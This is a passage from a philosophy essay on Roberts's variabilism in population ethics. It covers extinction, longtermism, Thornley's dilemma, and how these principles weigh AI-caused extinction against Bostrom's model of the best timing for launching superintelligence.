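Roberts uses the name "two-tier view" for the position that existential losses count, but less than ordinary ones. She asks its defenders for an exchange rate between the two kinds of loss, and she offers an example in which you are holding a bobcat kitten that faces some horror unless you rescue it. She asks whether creating a different, happy kitten could make it acceptable to abandon or mistreat this one. Roberts thinks it couldn't, even if you created twenty happy kittens, but she presents the case only to show that the question is open.

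The mistreatment version proves little. Giving cream to twenty existing kittens wouldn't make up for tormenting another one, but it doesn't follow that their enjoyment of the cream has no value. The rescue version is better evidence. You might be justified in leaving one kitten to rescue twenty existing ones, but creating twenty new ones seems no excuse at all. Even so, we would expect this if existential losses had very little weight, and McMahan's argument about extinction can work even if that weight is very small.

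Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, defend a similar position in terms of claims. They reply to Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who works within contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates principles nobody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns argues that people we never create can't object to a principle, because they don't exist to bear any burden. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that we can fail someone by withholding a benefit as well as by imposing a burden, and that the objection comes from the person in the outcome where they exist and are glad to be alive. Such "existential" claims may have lower priority than those of people who exist anyway.

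Beard and Kaczmarek avoid saying that never existing is as bad for someone as living at level zero, because that would paralyse contractualists. Almost any principle affects who will exist, so someone would always have a strong objection to it. Roberts does treat never existing as a loss measured from zero, and she escapes the paralysis only because she gives that loss no moral weight. Beard and Kaczmarek admit that they can't force a contractualist to recognise existential claims. Their argument shows that contractualism is compatible with such claims, but someone who accepts the loss distinction thesis can still reject them.

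McMahan lists several problems with a smaller weight, including what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls a sadistic conclusion. Suppose that the bad things in a new life count twice as much as the good things. A life with 30 units of good and 20 of bad is worth living, but it scores 30 - 40 = -10. A miserable life with 10 units of good and 30 of bad scores 10 - 60 = -50. Six lives worth living, which total -60, then count more heavily against an outcome than one miserable life. McMahan thinks his view may be able to escape this conclusion.

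He finds another problem in the common belief that our reason to have a happier child rather than a less happy one is stronger than our reason to have a happy child rather than none. It is hard to see how that could be true, since the difference between a good life and nothing seems at least as large as the difference between two good lives.

McMahan ends his extinction paper with a dilemma, which Roberts quotes. If our reason to create a well-off person is weak, our reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many of us believe. If our reason to create such a person is strong, it explains why extinction matters so much, but also means that people have a duty to have children far more often than most of us will accept.

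If a weak reason to create one person could become a strong reason to ensure that billions of future people exist, then a couple could also have a strong reason to have a child, since that child may have a great many descendants. Beard and Kaczmarek discuss Broome's road safety example. The wellbeing of the people saved by safer roads is generally small compared with that of all their descendants, yet nobody counts the descendants when deciding whether to make a road safer. Frick takes this as evidence that we are neutral about creating happy people.

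Beard and Kaczmarek disagree, because someone who was neutral only about good lives would still count the few descendants with bad lives, and would have to count those lives against road safety. They suggest that we ignore descendants because we have so little idea how their lives will go. This could also excuse a couple from thinking about their distant descendants. But extinction would prevent those same people from existing, so our ignorance also weakens the case against extinction, unless we can predict humanity's future better than one family's.

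Long before this exchange, Roberts treated the "extinction problem" as a leading challenge to her approach in "Person-Based Consequentialism and the Procreation Obligation" (2005). She answered that the obligations we recognise in ordinary life, including those to people who already exist, cast doubt on any general duty to create people whenever doing so would add to total wellbeing. Her answer makes the second half of McMahan's dilemma look worse, but it doesn't show that we have no reason to create people.

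### The value of humanity itself

McMahan infers from Glover's pill that extinction must be bad because of what happens to the people who never exist. Frick gives a different explanation in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). He thinks humanity has final value, meaning that it is worth preserving for its own sake and not just for the sake of its members. If everyone took the pill, something valuable would disappear even though nobody was worse off. On this view, we have reason to keep humanity going, but no reason to create happy people just because they would be happy.

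Roberts could accept the loss distinction thesis and also believe that humanity has final value. The thesis limits which losses to people can count morally, and the disappearance of humanity isn't a loss to any particular person.

In Roberts's extinction outcome, however, everybody has 10 and nobody who exists could have had more, so the existence condition implies that extinction isn't worse than survival, whatever value disappears with humanity. Her 2025 version of the condition applies to choices as well as outcomes, so choosing extinction can't be wrong in this case either. Roberts could allow that the end of humanity is bad in some non-moral sense, but Frick intends this badness to give us a moral reason.

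An avoidable headache for one member of the last generation would make little difference. That person would have an ordinary loss in the extinction outcome, so the existence condition would allow extinction to be worse than survival. But extinction without the headache would still be exactly as good as survival, assuming trichotomy and no losses among the additional people, so extinction with the headache could be worse only by as much as the headache matters. For humanity's final value to make any difference here, Roberts would have to give up the existence condition, even if she kept the loss distinction thesis.

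## Extinction risk, longtermism and AI

An early death is a much larger ordinary loss than a headache, and most ways humanity might end involve billions of early deaths. Roberts doesn't work through such a case, but we can apply her principles to one by adding a third outcome to the two she compares. In this outcome, a catastrophe kills everyone alive, which lowers each person's lifetime wellbeing from 10 to 4.

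| | Survival | Last generation | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing of each existing person | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Wellbeing of each future person | 10 | never exists | never exists |

The same people exist in the catastrophe and last-generation scenarios, and the catastrophe is worse for all of them. It is therefore the worse outcome by the Pareto reduction principle. The last-generation scenario is exactly as good as survival under restricted neutrality, so the catastrophe is worse than survival.

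The derivation works only if the middle outcome is accessible. The Pareto reduction principle can't rank the catastrophe below survival directly, because survival includes people who never exist in the catastrophe. Without the middle outcome, we could conclude only that survival isn't worse, since nobody in it has a loss. The requirement is easy to meet because, according to Bykvist, Roberts counts an outcome as accessible if agents have any non-zero probability of bringing it about. The last generation also needn't be content. If its members had only 5 because they badly wanted children, they would still be better off than in the catastrophe, and survival would still be no worse than the middle outcome.

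On variabilism, the number of people who would have come later makes no difference to how bad extinction is. We could put trillions of them in the survival column, all at 10, and the catastrophe would still be bad only because eight billion people each lose 6. Parfit held instead that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone is greater than the difference between killing nobody and killing 99%, because only extinction rules out all future generations. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, grant the ethics of this argument but question its assumption that the population would fully recover from anything short of extinction. Roberts would reject the ethics, because if every death is an equal loss, the first 99% of deaths are 99 times as bad as the last 1%.

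The derivation fails if future people have less than they could have had. Survival and the catastrophe then both rank below the last generation, but their ranking relative to each other is left open. If losses were simply added up, survival could rank below the killing of everyone alive. In the catastrophe, eight billion people would lose 6 each, or 48 billion in total. If a trillion future people each fell short of their best accessible life by just 0.05, their losses would total 50 billion. Roberts doesn't simply add up losses, and under her looser restriction some of these shortfalls wouldn't count against survival. But she needs some such limit, because otherwise adding more future people with such shortfalls makes survival look worse.

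### When survival has costs

Bykvist imagines that the only options are painless extinction and a future in which everyone born later lives in bliss. If humanity continued, one existing person, Grumpy, would be very slightly worse off, and nobody else alive would be affected. Everyone in the extinction outcome would also exist if humanity continued, and none of them would be better off, so the Pareto reduction principle ranks extinction higher. Since Roberts closely ties what we ought to do to how outcomes rank, her view implies that we ought to let humanity die out. Bykvist points out that this conflicts with the sort of widely shared intuition that Roberts wants to respect.

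Grumpy would rarely matter in practice. The principle applies only if nobody who exists in the extinction outcome would be better off with survival, so it doesn't apply if even one person would be slightly happier with grandchildren. Agents could probably also find a way to compensate Grumpy for the small loss. But the case still works as an objection to the theory, because if there really are only two options, the theory implies that one person's mild irritation outweighs any number of blissful lives.

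*Puzzles for Everyone* similarly objects that, if neutrality is true, a good enough party for people who already exist could more than make up for extinction. Roberts has to agree that painless extinction with the party is better than survival without it. But we would have to choose extinction only if we could not both hold the party and survive.

Roberts counters that if extinction is bad when other things are equal, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also be bad when survival makes life much worse for many people. Once we bring in probabilities, she argues, we seem bound to reach the fanatical conclusion that we may, or even must, drastically lower the wellbeing of everyone who does or will exist for the tiniest chance that humanity survives forever. She discusses this in chapter 6 of *The Existence Puzzles* and in "Two Dogmas of Population Ethics", a paper for *Utilitas*.

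On the total view, lowering the wellbeing of eight billion people from 10 to 2 loses 64 billion units of wellbeing. If humanity's survival would add a billion billion people at 10, it would add ten billion billion units, so a chance of about one in 156 million of securing survival would justify the sacrifice. If humanity could last forever, any chance, however small, would justify it.

In the film *Interstellar*, Professor Brand wants to populate a distant planet from frozen embryos, regardless of what happens to the people on a dying Earth. The pilot, Cooper, refuses to help if it requires abandoning them, and Roberts thinks he has "the correct moral calculation in mind".

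But someone who thinks extinction is bad needn't side with Brand, because the fanatical conclusion depends on how we treat tiny probabilities as well as on the value of missing lives. McMahan could ignore very small chances, or set an upper limit on how much extra lives can add. Variabilism doesn't prevent fanaticism by itself, either. Suppose there is a one-in-a-hundred-million chance that a billion billion people will come to exist at -10, and we can remove that chance only by reducing everyone alive from 10 to 2. All of these losses are ordinary. If we weight them by their probabilities and add them up, the expected loss to future people is 100 billion and the loss to us is 64 billion, so we must make the sacrifice. Roberts can avoid this conclusion because she leaves open whether to reject standard expected value theory, but her opponents can leave that open too.

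### What remains of longtermism

Longtermists hold that our effects on the far future are a key moral priority. Many of them argue that even a small reduction in extinction risk is very valuable, because far more people could live in the future than are alive today. On Roberts's view this argument fails, because if humanity goes extinct those people never exist, and the loss they incur by never existing doesn't count morally.

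Longtermist arguments about the quality of future lives are compatible with variabilism. Suppose that people will be alive in the year 3000 and that we can leave them either a stable climate or a ruined one. If we ruin it, they suffer ordinary losses, which count in full however far in the future they occur. Deaths in a future catastrophe count too, since the victims will exist by then. Roberts defends this restricted longtermism against William MacAskill. She argues that his unrestricted version relies on principles that assume Narveson was wrong to be neutral about creating happy people.

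Her version depends on her answer to the non-identity problem. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, uses this problem to question whether we have a duty to improve the far future, even if that would produce the most value. Roberts can reply, as she does about depletion, that the people in the worse future could have existed in a better one. But if Greene is right that the harm to each of them is minute, Roberts's reply gives us very little reason to help them.

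Katie Steele argues, according to Campbell and Torpman's preface to their volume, that conclusions about future threats to humanity don't depend much on the total view, because predictions about who may exist later inevitably affect the strength of our reasons. Roberts can agree about threats that would leave people alive and badly off. But if a threat would simply end humanity, she can count only the losses of the people it kills and any losses borne by people who lived before it.

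### Thornley's dilemma

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has an argument against every person-affecting view. It divides them into narrow views, on which you may have a barely happy child instead of a different, very happy one, and wide views, on which you may not. Roberts's view is narrow, since she accepts this result when neither child could have had more. Thornley tests narrow views with a case called Expanded Non-Identity:

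| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing of Amy | 1 | never exists | 10 |
| Wellbeing of Bobby | never exists | 100 | 10 |

If only options 1 and 2 are available, a narrow view permits both. When option 3 is added, Thornley finds it implausible to permit option 1, because option 3 looks better, and implausible to permit option 3, because option 2 looks better. But if only option 2 is permissible, then adding option 3 has made option 1 wrong even though we shouldn't choose option 3, and Thornley finds that implausible too.

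Roberts's principles rule out option 3. Bobby is the only person who exists in option 2, and option 3 is worse for him, so the Pareto reduction principle implies that option 3 is worse than option 2. Option 1 is harder to assess because Amy could have had 10. If her loss of 9 counts against option 1, only option 2 is permissible. Roberts has less reason than most philosophers to object to this result, since a third outcome also changes how two others compare in Charlotte's case.

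Amy's complaint is weak, however, if the only way to give her 10 would leave Bobby 90 worse off. If Roberts's looser restriction allows us to ignore option 3 because choosing it would be wrong, Amy's loss no longer makes option 1 wrong. But then it is permissible to create Amy at 1 when we could have created both her at 10 and a second happy child. Roberts must accept at least one of these implausible verdicts.

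Roberts avoids Thornley's objection to wide views because she doesn't require you to have the happier child when you choose between two. If you must have the happier child, it is unclear what you must do when you decide about one child now and the other decades later. Thornley argues that on wide views the answer depends on things that seem irrelevant, such as whether you carry out your choice by pulling one lever or two.

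### Extinction caused by AI

Roberts's main writings on variabilism don't discuss AI, so the following verdicts apply her principles but are not claims she has made. If AI suddenly killed everyone, this would be the catastrophe derived above. With eight billion people alive, reducing its probability by one percentage point prevents 80 million expected deaths. That is about as many people as die from all causes in fifteen months, at the current rate of 170,000 a day. Variabilism therefore gives us a very strong reason to prevent such a catastrophe, without any appeal to future generations.

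A slow decline in births is different. Suppose people gladly stop having children because AI has given them lives they prefer. If the last of them are well cared for in old age, nobody loses anything and the outcome is no worse than survival. The verdict would change if companies designed AI companions to keep people from families that would have made them happier, since those people would suffer ordinary losses.

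AI might also replace us with conscious minds of its own kind. Roberts (2016), in *Modal Ethics Part II*, treats consciousness as necessary but not sufficient for being a person, and since it needn't be human consciousness, machines could be persons. If AI killed humanity and then created trillions of blissful digital minds, the outcome could easily be better than human survival on the total view. On Roberts's view, the new minds' happiness would do nothing to offset the killing, so the outcome would be worse than survival by the same derivation as before. If humanity died out willingly and the machines came afterwards, the outcome would be no worse than survival, provided the machines had as much wellbeing as anyone could have given them. Any avoidable suffering of theirs would count fully against the outcome.

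Copying digital minds makes variabilism harder to apply. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley uses cases in which one person splits into two to argue that person-affecting views either face versions of the problems that trouble impersonal views or turn out not to be very person-affecting. Such splitting could be routine for software minds. Roberts assumes that you survive as the same person through a chain of psychological connections, and each copy would have such connections to the original. If every copy is the same person, failing to make another happy copy might deprive someone who already exists, which is an ordinary loss, and the number of possible lives would matter again. If the copies are different people, Roberts needs another account of what makes someone the same person.

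Finally, AI could leave humanity alive but miserable. Suppose existing people and all their descendants have lives at -5. This is worse than the catastrophe, because everyone who dies in the catastrophe also exists here and is worse off. The number of future people matters a great deal in this case, since each has an ordinary loss. Someone who accepts variabilism should therefore worry about the size of a miserable future, even though the size of a happy one gives them no reason to prevent extinction.

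### AI's benefits for people alive now

The figure of 80 million expected deaths covers only one side of the decision, because advanced AI might also save lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the two sides for people who already exist, leaving out future generations and digital minds. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. If it goes well, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching it now rather than never increases life expectancy if

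(1 - *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds as long as *x* is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the benefit. If superintelligence would extend the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the same calculation gives a threshold of 33%.

Adding the option of waiting to the choice between launching now and never launching changes the result considerably. Suppose that the risk starts at 50% and that safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best delay is then a little over nine years, which brings the risk down to about 19%. Expected remaining life is about 910 years with this delay, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. The best policy in that model, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often a pause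 of months or a few years just before deployment, sometimes with faster development beforehand.

Bostrom's simple model probably overstates how many lives would be lost by delaying superintelligence. It gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, to match a 40-year life expectancy. But Bostrom also cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the people alive. A short delay would therefore lose about a third as many lives as the model implies, although death rates among people now alive will rise as they age. Even if superintelligence could prevent all 62 million deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

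Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent". Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In the online discussion of the paper, a reply defends its focus on existing people as possibly one component of a more plausible view, not as the correct moral stance.

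Variabilism supports part of Bostrom's approach. He notes that from an impersonal perspective even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk. On Roberts's view, people who would never exist because of extinction provide no reason for such delays. But she counts everyone who will exist, including people born after the launch, while Bostrom counts only those alive now. If a hasty launch cured ageing but left later generations under a cruel or incompetent regime, Roberts would count their losses in full and Bostrom's calculation would omit them, so her view could justify a longer wait.

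Roberts would also question Bostrom's use of averages. She judges the gamble on the distant planet from each person's position, and no AI launch date is the best gamble for everyone. Bostrom recognises that old and sick people generally have reason to prefer an earlier launch, since they may not survive a delay, while young and healthy people can wait for a safer system. He suggests that giving priority to the worse off would favour an earlier date. Under variabilism, the losses on both sides are ordinary, so the distinction between ordinary and existential losses can't settle whose interests should prevail.
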